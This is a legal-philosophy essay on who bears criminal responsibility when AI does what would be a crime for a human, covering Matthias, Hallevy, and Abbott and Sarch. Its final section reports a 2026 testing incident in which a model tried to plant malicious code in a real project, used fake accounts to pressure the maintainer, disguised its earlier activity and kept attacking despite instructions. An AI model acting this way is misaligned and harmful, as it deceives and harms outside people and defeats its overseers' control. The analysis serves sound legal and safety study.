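# Who is criminally responsible when an AI does what would be a crime for a human

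## What a crime requires, and Matthias's argument that no one may be responsible

Criminal law punishes people for wrongful acts done with a guilty state of mind. It also punishes companies for such acts by the people who act for them. An AI system can now do things on its own that would be crimes if a human did them, such as breaking into a computer, sometimes without any human intending it. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch call such conduct "AI crime", a label that does not imply the machine is guilty of anything.

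Scholars disagree about who, if anyone, should be held responsible when an AI does what would be a crime for a human. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that for a growing class of machine actions, society cannot justly hold anyone responsible. Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal lawyer, maintains that existing criminal law applies to both the people behind the machine and the machine itself. Abbott and Sarch concluded in 2019 that punishing an AI would be coherent but unjustified. They call a case a "Hard AI Crime" when no identifiable person acted with criminal fault, or when tracing the crime to such a person is impractical or bad policy, and such cases will be common if Matthias is right.

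### The elements of a crime

Suppose a shopkeeper uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to track a rival's prices. The agent guesses a password, gets into the rival's computer and deletes its order book. Has the shopkeeper committed a crime?

Most crimes require an outward part, the *actus reus*, and a state of mind, the *mens rea*. The actus reus may be an act, an omission or a result. The usual American definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 for state legislatures to borrow from. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. New Hampshire's statute *General Requirements of Culpability*, for instance, has the same four grades of mens rea as the Code.

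Under the Code, guilt must rest on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. An "act" is a bodily movement, and reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary. An omission counts only if the definition of the offence says it does or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. The agent deleted the order book, so the deletion was not an act of the shopkeeper's. He started the agent and perhaps failed to stop it, and a prosecution has to begin there unless some further rule lets a court treat the agent's conduct as his.

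Mens rea has four grades, from purpose down to negligence. The shopkeeper acted *purposely* if his conscious object was to wreck the order book. He acted *knowingly* if he only wanted the prices but was aware that the damage was practically certain. He acted *recklessly* if he consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the damage, for example by letting the agent run even though he knew it had tried passwords on another site the week before. He acted *negligently* if he was unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it, perhaps because the instructions warned of it.

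For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires that ignoring or missing the risk be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the defendant's situation, so ordinary carelessness falls short. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough for a conviction, but negligence is not. This default matters a good deal for AI. If the statute on damaging other people's data doesn't specify a state of mind, a shopkeeper who was merely negligent has committed no crime under it.

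Some offences, known as strict liability offences, require no proof of fault. The Code mostly confines strict liability to minor offences called "violations" and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* that evidence of care is no defence to such offences. If running software that damages someone else's data were a strict liability offence, the shopkeeper would be guilty even if he had installed every safeguard on the market.

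The rival can also bring a civil claim for its own losses, which it has to prove only on the balance of probabilities. A prosecutor acts for the state and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction carries public condemnation and possibly prison. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensatory liability, which is about repaying victims, from punitive liability, which is about suffering for a wrong. He thinks strict liability, rules that make one person answer for another's conduct, and public insurance funds are plausible ways to compensate victims of robots even when no one was at fault, but none of them shows that anyone deserves punishment.

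### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* (2004) with the claim that responsibility requires control. On his account, a person is justly responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of them. He explains in his first footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. This is convenient in a short paper, but it blurs the difference between owing compensation for a harm and being criminally guilty of it.

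Matthias argues that with ordinary machines, control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating manual. (In current terms, the manufacturer is the *developer*, who designs and trains the system, and the operator is the *deployer*, who puts it to work.) The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so a deployer who follows it can predict what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the developer. The same reasoning applies to a candle, although people know how to use one without written instructions. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

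Sometimes neither the manufacturer nor the operator is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. No one is to blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias accepts that harm without a culprit already happens, but he claims that learning machines will cause it regularly, because a manual can no longer transfer control of the machine from the manufacturer to the operator.

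They break it, first, because their rules change in use. If the Mars vehicle has a program that stores pictures of the ground with a note of how hard each stretch was to cross, it will soon be steering by things it recorded on Mars, none of which were in the program at launch. If it then drives into a hole, the technician will not have given a command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written.

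No one can directly inspect what such a machine has learned, either. Older AI programs stored knowledge as explicit rules, which an engineer could read and correct. A neural network stores it as many numerical connection strengths, or weights, and the only way to find out what the network has learned is to test it on examples. Matthias adds that machines using reinforcement learning improve by trial and error. The ones he has in mind do so while already in use, so their designers have to permit mistakes. Human supervision is also often impossible. The machine may act too fast or have better information than its supervisor, or it may have been built because no expert is available, like a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist.

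Matthias's argument is clearest in his lift example. One learning program controls all sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor office tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the program should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it should unlearn the habit. If a lift then leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost, the developer can say that the program had changed its own parameters since delivery. It might be possible to prove mathematically that the program will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but that proof wouldn't help predict what one lift will do on a particular afternoon. Matthias concludes that the developer could neither predict nor prevent the event, and so cannot justly be held responsible for it.

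Matthias also describes an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures him. He asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody is responsible, and leaves the question open.

The last premise is that society will not give up these machines, since jobs like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs. Matthias concludes that either we blame people for actions they could not control, which is unjust, or no one is responsible. He uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which nobody had enough control to take responsibility.

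### Predicting an act and foreseeing a risk

The argument is weakest where Matthias moves from "could not have predicted this act" to "is not responsible". Recklessness and negligence concern risk, and a person can foresee a risk without being able to predict the particular act that causes the harm. A prosecutor would have to show that the shopkeeper was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the agent would damage somebody's data or, for negligence, that he should have been aware of it. She would not have to show that he knew which password the agent would guess or on which night, since nobody could have predicted those details.

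Matthias comes close to this point twice, both times in a footnote. In footnote 8 he concedes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of their dangers in the manual, but he calls that "a different point" and moves on. The point is central to criminal law, because a prosecutor would charge the human act of selling the machine or switching it on.

In footnote 19, Matthias considers statistical knowledge, for example that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He dismisses it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But a known failure rate could support a charge of recklessness, since it shows that the developer knew failures would happen and roughly how often. It could equally help the defence, because if the failures are rare and do little harm, the risk is not substantial or the benefits justify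 it. The risk of a late lift is surely worth taking, but the risk from a robot that changes its gait at speed in a home with a toddler may not be.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, makes a similar argument using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but most people would hold him responsible because he knew of the danger when he chose to drive. (This fits the Code, under which the convulsion is not a voluntary act but getting into the car is.) The chapter argues that users of self-driving cars are in the same position. They cannot tell whether or when the car will crash, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar, and users should know about them.

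The chapter's principle that whoever takes a risk is responsible for it is a little too broad for criminal law, though. Under the Code, the risk must also be substantial and unjustifiable, and taking it must be a gross deviation from proper conduct. Someone who buys and uses a well-tested self-driving car takes a risk on each trip but commits no crime by doing so. The chapter also concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where the consequences were unforeseeable.

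A defence of Matthias can begin from that concession. Danaher argues that as machines learn to behave in ways their programmers never expected, the programmers will neither intend the resulting harm nor be reckless about it. One could reply that building any highly autonomous machine is itself reckless. He finds that unwelcome, because we do not treat the makers of other useful devices so harshly, and because it is unfair to punish people for what they could not reasonably have expected. He adds that where some blame does reach the makers, it may be too slight, and shared among too many people, to match the gravity of the harm.

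The grades of mens rea support his point. An employee who deleted the order book on purpose would be guilty of a purposeful crime. If the agent deleted it, the shopkeeper is guilty at most of recklessness, and may be guilty of nothing if he was only negligent. So criminal law has a gap, but a much smaller one than Matthias describes. The gap consists of harms of a kind nobody could foresee, risks that were worth taking, and lapses too slight for the offence.

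### The philosophers' replies

Part of the trouble is that "responsibility" means several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, split the gap into four:

- a gap in culpability, when no one is rightly to blame for a harm;
- a gap in moral accountability, when people cannot explain to one another what they did with the machine's help, like a doctor who cannot give reasons for a diagnosis;
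- a gap in public accountability, when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens;
- a gap in active responsibility, when engineers and users do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm.

Matthias describes the gap in culpability, the only gap that decides whether someone is guilty of a crime. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call him a "fatalist" for treating it as new and intractable. Bureaucracies and companies produced harms without a culprit long before machines could learn, because many people took part in each decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticize, almost as strongly, the "deflationists", who reply that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault too, and that this is acceptable if everyone took reasonable care. But nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with AI.

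Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there is no responsibility gap because the idea contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there cannot be a reason to do the impossible. They conclude that either the harm was an accident or somebody is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is to blame for getting into the car. With a self-driving car, that person may be a negligent engineer.

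The argument is neat, but it works better against their definition of the gap than against Matthias's. He defines the gap by a lack of control, and he is willing to say that nobody was to blame for the lost Mars vehicle. Their positive proposal, the "control gap", is more useful here. Such a gap exists when a machine lacks the control it ought to have and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk, and they place the duty to close it on designers, manufacturers and regulators. This is close to criminal law's idea of an unjustifiable risk.

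Kiener goes further and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility. In his view, a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck alone still owes the parents an answer, and so do the many people who build, test and use a self-driving lorry that does the same. That may well be right, but Kiener separates this duty to answer from blame and punishment, so it gives a prosecutor no grounds for a charge.

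Danaher cites psychological experiments in which people punish according to what they think the wrongdoer deserves, even when they claim to favour deterrence. He expects that when a robot does harm, people will look for someone who deserves punishment, and often there will be no such person. He calls this mismatch the *retribution gap*. He grants that someone who believes strictly in punishing people as they deserve could see no problem here, since no guilty person goes free. But he worries that an angry public may make a scapegoat of whichever human is nearest.

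Matthias has not abandoned his argument. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he spoke of the gap widening into a "responsibility abyss", but he had also come to think that AI was not the main problem, because powerful companies already escape responsibility without it.

### Matthias's technical premises and today's AI agents

Matthias wrote about robot dogs and lifts. Most of today's agents run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, and some of his premises fit them better than others.

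The premise that the rules change in use is only partly true. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in service, but the agent built around it changes. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe long-running agents that remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour over time. This distinction matters for fault because a developer can test the same model that customers will use, which the maker of a self-adjusting lift could not do. However, an agent with months of memories is no longer quite what the developer tested.

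The premise about errors has also weakened, because trial and error now happens mostly in training, before release. Agents still make many mistakes, but when the shopkeeper's agent deletes an order book, its designer hardly had to allow that mistake for the agent to learn.

Matthias's points about opacity and supervision look stronger than they did in 2004. The weights of a large model are no easier to read than those of the small networks he discussed, although an agent that works in text leaves a written record of its steps. Agents also now interact with one another without a human in between. In *A Criminology of Machines*, the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli (2025) warns that these interactions can produce behaviour that no one programmed and that is hard to detect, explain or control. He also reports that agents are used in finance, logistics and the military, which supports Matthias's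 premise that society will not give them up.

Yet Campedelli also names harms that may follow, including fraud, manipulation and discrimination. Once researchers publish such lists, it becomes difficult for a developer to say that no one could foresee the risk, even if no one could predict the specific act. The intrusions by AI models in July 2026 make it even harder to call a break-in unforeseeable.

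The best modern case for Matthias's argument may be one that Leibo and colleagues imagine. An agent earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It then causes harm, and no responsible person can be found. Even here, somebody chose to build a machine that could run without an owner, and the risk was foreseeable, but a court cannot try that person if they have died.

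## Hallevy's three models of criminal liability for AI

Gabriel Hallevy sets out three models of criminal liability for AI in two overlapping articles of 2010, *I, Robot* and *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*. In the third model, the machine itself is the defendant. Hallevy would therefore try an agent that causes harm after its owner's death, when there may be no human left to prosecute. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, in Bar News, the journal of the New South Wales Bar, counts his work among the more influential in the field. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sorts the scholars in this debate into expansionists, moderates and skeptics, and places Hallevy among the expansionists, calling him "the AI 'Believer'".

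Hallevy starts from the premise that an entity is guilty of an offence if it meets the actus reus and the mens rea. He insists that the law requires nothing else, whether the entity is a human, a company or a robot. A spider can bite someone and a parrot can repeat a libel, but neither commits a crime because neither has the mens rea.

One of Hallevy's examples fits all three of his models with small changes. It comes from the second article, which also exists in Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). A developer writes software to protect a computer system from internet threats. A few days after activation, the software works out that the best method is to enter sites it has marked as dangerous and destroy the harmful programs it finds there. Doing this is a computer crime, although the developer did not want it to happen.

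### Model one: the AI as an innocent agent

Hallevy calls the first model "perpetration via another". It rests on *innocent agency*, the rule that someone who uses a person incapable of guilt, such as a child, to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. In this model the machine takes the child's place, and the guilty person is the developer (Hallevy's "programmer") or the deployer (his "user"), whichever of them used it to commit the crime.

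Hallevy imagines a developer who writes a factory robot's software so that it will burn the factory down at night, and a householder who orders a servant robot to assault any intruder. The law treats the robot's act as the human's, but the mens rea must be the human's own, so a prosecutor must prove that the developer or householder had the intent or knowledge that the offence requires. If the developer of the security software had designed it to break into other people's computers, he, not the software, would be guilty of the break-ins.

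The model does not apply when the machine does something nobody designed or ordered it to do. Just Security, an online law journal, makes a similar point about current law on generative AI. The main offender must usually have acted knowingly or wilfully, so the technology's unpredictability arguably shields its creators from liability.

Hallevy also thinks the model suits only old-fashioned AI, or modern AI whose advanced capabilities the human does not use. This limit is harder to defend. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a modern agent to break into a rival's computer, leaves the method to the agent, and the agent succeeds. He intended the break-in, so it would be odd if he had a better defence because his tool was more capable. Hallevy could still convict him as the machine's accomplice, but only if the machine itself is guilty of the crime.

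### Model two: a crime that nobody ordered

The second model is named after the *natural-and-probable-consequence* doctrine. Under this rule about accomplices, someone who helps with or encourages one crime is also liable for further crimes that naturally and probably follow from it. Hallevy applies the doctrine to two quite different kinds of case.

In the first, the human was merely negligent. A developer programs an autopilot to protect its mission but sets no limit on taking human life. When the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the autopilot treats this as a threat to the mission and kills him by cutting off his air supply or firing the ejection seat. Hallevy would convict the developer of negligent homicide, provided the legal system has such an offence, but not of murder or any other offence that requires knowledge or intent.

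The same reasoning helps a prosecutor less in the case of the security software. Even if a reasonable developer would have foreseen break-ins, the *Model Penal Code*'s default rule means that the prosecutor also needs a computer offence whose statute expressly covers negligence.

In the second kind of case, the machine commits a different crime from the one the human planned. A developer programs a robot to rob a bank, and it kills someone who resists. Hallevy would convict the developer of the robbery and also of manslaughter or murder, as if the developer had killed knowingly, because setting up a violent crime is far more dangerous than carelessness. Likewise, a deployer who sends the security software to copy a rival's files would also be guilty of destroying them if the software wiped the server and that was a natural and probable consequence of the theft.

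The doctrine's name suits the bank robbery but not the autopilot case. Hallevy explains that courts developed the rule for people who had joined in a criminal scheme, and nobody in the autopilot case had done so. He calls it "a pure case of negligence", and a prosecutor could bring it under the ordinary law of negligent homicide without any rule about accomplices. Hallevy also writes that the model allows liability for negligence "even when the specific offense requires a different state of mind", which might mislead readers into thinking a careless developer could be guilty of murder. He later limits the liability of people who were merely careless to offences of negligence.

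An accomplice is normally liable for a crime that somebody else committed, but if the robot in the bank robbery is an innocent agent, it committed no crime. Either the robot is guilty as well, or the court has to treat the developer as the killer and find some other basis for a murder conviction. The *Model Penal Code* doesn't adopt the natural-probable-consequence doctrine, and it generally requires an accomplice to have had the purpose of promoting or assisting the offence in question.

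Both versions limit liability to what a reasonable person could have foreseen. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, adds a practical limit. When bad programming or testing causes a malfunction, human liability can be an adequate answer, but only if someone can identify the individual at fault. Hallevy therefore leaves much the same gap in human liability that remained after the criticisms of Matthias, and he fills it by holding the machine itself criminally liable.

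### Model three: convicting the machine

Under the direct liability model, the AI is the defendant. Hallevy considers the actus reus easy to establish. A robot that moves its hydraulic arm and hits someone has performed the act that assault requires, and a robot that does nothing when it has a duty to act meets the requirement by omission.

Hallevy admits that mens rea is the real challenge, and he addresses it by defining knowledge and intent. He defines knowledge as receiving factual data through the senses and understanding it. A robot has cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and its processors analyse their data in a way that, he says, parallels human understanding. He defines intent as aiming for something to happen, and a developer can give a robot an aim. Machines may be incapable of love, hatred and jealousy, but few offences require them. He allows that hate crimes may be an exception.

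On these definitions, the security software knew that it was deleting programs and intended to delete them. Its guilt would still depend on the offence. If the statute requires the intruder to know that he had no permission to enter, software that recorded how dangerous each site was but not whether it had permission to enter would not meet that requirement.

Hallevy then adapts the defences. Insanity might cover a malfunction that corrupts the machine's analysis, and a computer virus might count as intoxication. Some defences apply unchanged. A police robot that follows an illegal order to arrest someone has the same defence as a human officer if the order is not obviously illegal.

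To adapt punishments to AI, Hallevy asks what a penalty means for a human, how it would affect a machine, and what practical measure would have the same meaning. Deleting the software would replace the death penalty, and a period out of use would replace prison. A robot could do community service by working for the public. Fines are harder to apply because most robots own nothing, but he suggests collecting them as labour. These punishments are easiest to picture for a single robot running one program. A large language model may be running in thousands of copies, and deleting one would not stop the others from doing the same thing.

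Hallevy uses companies as a precedent and asks why the law should treat robots differently. Roman law inspired a long-standing view that a company could not commit a crime, and by his account no English court held one criminally liable until 1635. Although companies have "neither body nor soul", the law came to attribute both elements of a crime to them and adjusted the penalties to suit them.

### Convicting the machine without excusing the human

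The models can apply together. Hallevy writes that criminal liability is "not to be divided, but rather, added", so convicting the machine does not reduce a human's guilt. If the developer of the security software was negligent and the software met the elements of an offence, a court could convict the developer under the second model and the software under the third. If one AI programs another to commit a crime, the first is directly liable and the second may be its innocent agent. Hallevy expects the combination to make criminal liability much harder to evade.

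In *Robot Criminals* (2019), legal scholar Ying Hu also holds that a robot's guilt leaves its makers, trainers and owners as liable as before, but she would convict far fewer machines. To be convicted, a robot must be able to make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons for them. If such a robot falls below society's minimum moral standards, calling it a criminal condemns the wrong and may ease the emotional harm to victims. Hu also expects practical benefits, such as help in identifying the people at fault.

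The security software would fail her test, because it assesses threats and makes no moral decisions. Today's language-model agents come closer, since they can discuss right and wrong and give reasons for their actions. But the reasons they give, however fluently, may not be the real ones, and a court applying Hu's third condition would need some way to tell whether they are.

### Are the elements of an offence enough?

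Hu's conditions imply that guilt requires more than meeting the elements of an offence, and Hallevy's discussion of children suggests the same. A small child who takes a friend's toy may know whose it is and mean to keep it, which would meet both elements of theft. The law still exempts her because, as Hallevy explains, young children cannot understand why their conduct was wrong. He asks whether machines should have the same exemption and replies that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden, a reply he would not need if meeting the elements were enough.

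Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, explicitly treat the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility as a third requirement, alongside actus reus and mens rea. Hallevy could answer that incapacity is only a defence, so a machine that meets the elements of an offence is guilty unless someone shows that it lacks those capacities. That is a fair reading of him, but it moves the dispute to the defence, where he says very little about machines. A machine's ability to sort the permitted from the forbidden does not show that it understands wrongdoing, since a spam filter can do the same.

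Hallevy's definitions also make it hard to deny that the spider has a mens rea. A spider senses a fly in its web, processes the information and acts with the apparent aim of catching the fly. If that amounts to knowledge and intent, the spider has a mens rea. If "understanding" means something more, Hallevy has to show that robots have it, and his comparison between processors and brains is too loose to show that.

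Hallevy's second article opens with a case that shows how easily a description can attribute intent to a machine. In 1981 a robot killed a 37-year-old worker in a Japanese factory. Hallevy writes that the robot wrongly identified the man as a threat to its mission and calculated that pushing him into a nearby machine was the most efficient way to remove him. IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* calls this account sensational. It reports that the worker, Kenji Urada, was checking a malfunctioning robot at a Kawasaki plant and apparently switched it on by accident after jumping a safety fence. On that version, the robot had no aim concerning Urada. A court trying a machine would need evidence of what data the machine had and what it was built to pursue, not just a plausible story about its movements.

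Hallevy argues that there is no substantive legal difference between convicting a robot and convicting a company, since neither has a soul. The comparison is weaker than it first looks, because a company acts only through people. Under *respondeat superior*, the American rule for attributing an employee's crime to the company, a court finds the mens rea in a human being. Under the third model there may be no such human, so the machine's own states have to count as knowledge and intent. The history of companies shows that criminal law can cover defendants without bodies or feelings and that courts can adapt penalties to them, but it doesn't show that a machine has the kind of mind the law requires. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, accepts that companies can be criminally liable but thinks it at least premature to hold AI systems directly accountable, because they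 lack meaningful purposes and self-awareness.

Hallevy has kept the three models but softened his case for the third. His 2013 book *When Robots Kill* dealt with physical robots and homicide, and according to Charney's review, he held that criminal law would need no major theoretical revision to cover AI. *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) extends the theory to all advanced AI systems and all types of offence, and covers negligence and strict liability separately. He restated the models in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019) and in a 2024 chapter of the same name, still as a way of coping with AI within the current definitions of criminal law.

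In *I, Robot*, Hallevy called it "outrageous" not to subject robots to human laws. In the preface to the 2015 book, he says that perhaps machines should not be criminally liable, "at least yet", but that such liability, an "odd consequence", is inevitable unless the law changes its basic definitions. His argument therefore depends on keeping those definitions, and a critic can reply that if the conclusion is odd, the two-element definition may be incomplete.

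The consequence may not be inevitable even under present law. Offences apply to persons, and the *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but does not mention machines. To charge the security software under a statute that follows the Code, a prosecutor would first have to persuade a court to read "person" more broadly than the text suggests, or persuade the legislature to change the definition.

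## Abbott and Sarch on whether to punish the AI itself

In 2015, Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a shopping program made as an art project, along with the things it had bought. Each week the program received $100 in bitcoin and bought something from an online marketplace. A Swiss gallery displayed the purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police eventually returned everything except the Ecstasy, and the prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug was a reasonable way to start a public debate.

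In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch open with this case and call it relatively straightforward. In the United States, a prosecutor could have charged the people who supplied the bitcoin and hosted the exhibition. They then imagine a variant, "Random Shopper", which buys necessities for college dorms. At first it buys only from Amazon, but it learns from users that other sites are cheaper and that people have a broader idea of what a necessity is. Then it buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. In another version, a program that shops for Harvard students learns to buy radioactive material, and students die.

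The innocent agency rule does not apply to the shopping program, because nobody meant it to make the purchase, and nobody was negligent, because the purchase was unforeseeable. Abbott and Sarch also consider *constructive liability*, which makes someone who commits one crime answer for further harm that they did not foresee. For example, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack may be guilty of murder. Hackers could be liable in the same way if their AI knocks out an electricity grid while stealing money. The developers of the shopping program could not, because they committed no first crime.

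### Hard AI Crime

Abbott and Sarch expect almost all AI crimes to be *reducible*, meaning a court can trace them to the criminal fault of particular people. They call the rest Hard AI Crimes. In one example, two expert programmers separately write code for a self-driving car. Their code interacts in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts steering into people in striped shirts. Neither programmer acted unreasonably, so presumably neither is guilty of a crime.

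A crime can be irreducible even when somebody did something wrong. Suppose that thousands of volunteers wrote the car's code over many years, and no court could realistically work out who contributed what. Abbott and Sarch call this *practical irreducibility*. Or suppose that each of the two programmers made a slip too small to deserve a criminal charge, and together the slips made the car deadly. The law could trace the deaths to them but would have good reason not to. This is *legal irreducibility*. Abbott and Sarch set aside cases in which the police can't find the culprit, like the anonymous author of a computer virus, because that problem exists without AI.

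Abbott and Sarch say the case for punishing the car depends on whether punishment would do enough good, whether it would breach limits such as the rule against punishing anyone more than they deserve, and whether something else would work better.

### What punishing an AI could achieve

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that deterrence works only on moral agents who can see that their own choices resemble those of someone the law has punished. Abbott and Sarch largely agree that punishment would not deter today's AI. Someone could build a system that changed its behaviour after a conviction, but building one that obeyed the law in the first place might be more effective. Abbott and Sarch instead have in mind deterring people. If a court can order the destruction of a program that does serious harm, its developers, owners and users have a reason to take more care, because they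 stand to lose the income from it.

This benefit is smallest in the cases that matter most here, such as the striped-shirt case, where the programmers had already taken reasonable care. The threat of losing the car might make them test it for longer, or give up on a useful product. Making the owner pay damages would have much the same effect without prosecuting the car.

Punishment also expresses condemnation. Christina Mulligan, a law professor, argues that revenge against a robot may be necessary to give its victims psychological satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch add that people readily treat machines as if they had minds, so people may lose respect for the law if it does not condemn a robot they blame. The impulse to punish nonhumans is much older than robots. In 1494, a French judge sentenced a pig to hang for killing a baby, as Wilson (2024) recounts in *Governing "Things"*.

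There is some experimental evidence of this wish to punish. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the few existing studies. In work by Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them, but were largely unwilling to grant an AI assets or independence, which the researchers considered preconditions for punishing it. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or stop the AI from repeating its mistake, and thought it could help only by reforming the system. Ferdig and Mishra found that participants would give up some of their own money to reduce a computer program's share after it had divided a fund unfairly. Afterwards, the same participants recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

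So people want to punish machines, at least on impulse, but these studies don't show that a conviction would satisfy anyone. Ungless and colleagues point out that the public may not regard deletion as harmful to an AI. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what victims want from the law after an AI causes harm and what the law does.

Abbott and Sarch themselves have doubts about the expressive argument. A popular punishment isn't necessarily just, and convicting machines to placate an angry public comes close to mob justice. A conviction might also send the message that an AI is an actor on a par with a human.

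### Can an AI be guilty?

One objection to punishing an AI is that a machine has no mental states, so it can never meet the mens rea requirement of an offence. A broader objection is that a machine can't weigh reasons, so it isn't the sort of thing that criminal law exists to condemn. Abbott and Sarch offer three answers.

One way to attribute a guilty mind to an AI is to extend *respondeat superior* so that courts could treat the state of mind of its developer, owner or user as the AI's own. But in a Hard AI Crime there may be no person with a guilty mind, and where there is one, the prosecutor can usually charge that person directly.

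Another answer is to create strict liability offences that only an AI can commit. Strict criminal liability is unjust to humans because it brands innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch think this worry mostly disappears with AI because they take it to have no consciousness or well-being, though they say the case would be different if it could feel pleasure and pain. Even strict liability requires a voluntary act, however, and it is unclear how something without mental states could perform one. A legislature could drop the requirement for these offences, or impose a duty on AI to avoid certain harms and treat each failure as an omission. But a conviction that needs no fault condemns only weakly, and condemnation was one of the main reasons for convicting the AI.

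The most ambitious answer is to define mens rea by how a system behaves. Abbott and Sarch start from the view that a person is criminally culpable if their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. A company shows insufficient regard if it learns from its employees that its waste is leaking into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI would do so if it could take account of people's interests and the law's requirements but acted without giving them proper weight.

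Abbott and Sarch draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman to explain intent. Someone who intends an outcome, unlike someone who merely foresees it, watches for signs of success or failure and adjusts what they do to make the outcome more likely. In this functional sense, a self-driving car would intend to hit a pedestrian if it looked for ways to make the collision more likely and acted on them, even if the collision was not its final goal. For example, Abbott and Sarch suspect that a car would count as hitting people intentionally if it did so to reduce the shadows on the road.

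On the functional account, an AI knows a fact if it has enough of the dispositions that go with being practically certain of it, such as affirming the fact when asked, acting as if it were true, and revising its plans on learning that it is in doubt. An AI could likewise be reckless if it had the dispositions that go with being aware of a substantial risk.

This account requires more of a machine than Hallevy's direct liability model does. The spider may have something like intent, but it isn't culpable, because it can't take account of the law or of anyone's legally protected interests.

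### Applying the account to the July 2026 attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

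Abbott and Sarch wrote seven years before the incident, so any verdict on Mythos 5 comes from applying their account, not from them.

Intent is fairly easy to establish. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. But when someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. In functional terms, it was adjusting its behaviour to make acceptance of the code more likely. That counts as intent even though getting the code accepted was only a means of solving the test. Because the attack failed, a prosecutor would have to charge an attempt, which generally requires purpose, and the evidence of purpose is good.

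It is harder to say whether the model knew that its target was a real person outside the test. During the incident it wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools, so that nothing reached the internet. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. After about four additions, the model answered more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack was harmful and out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

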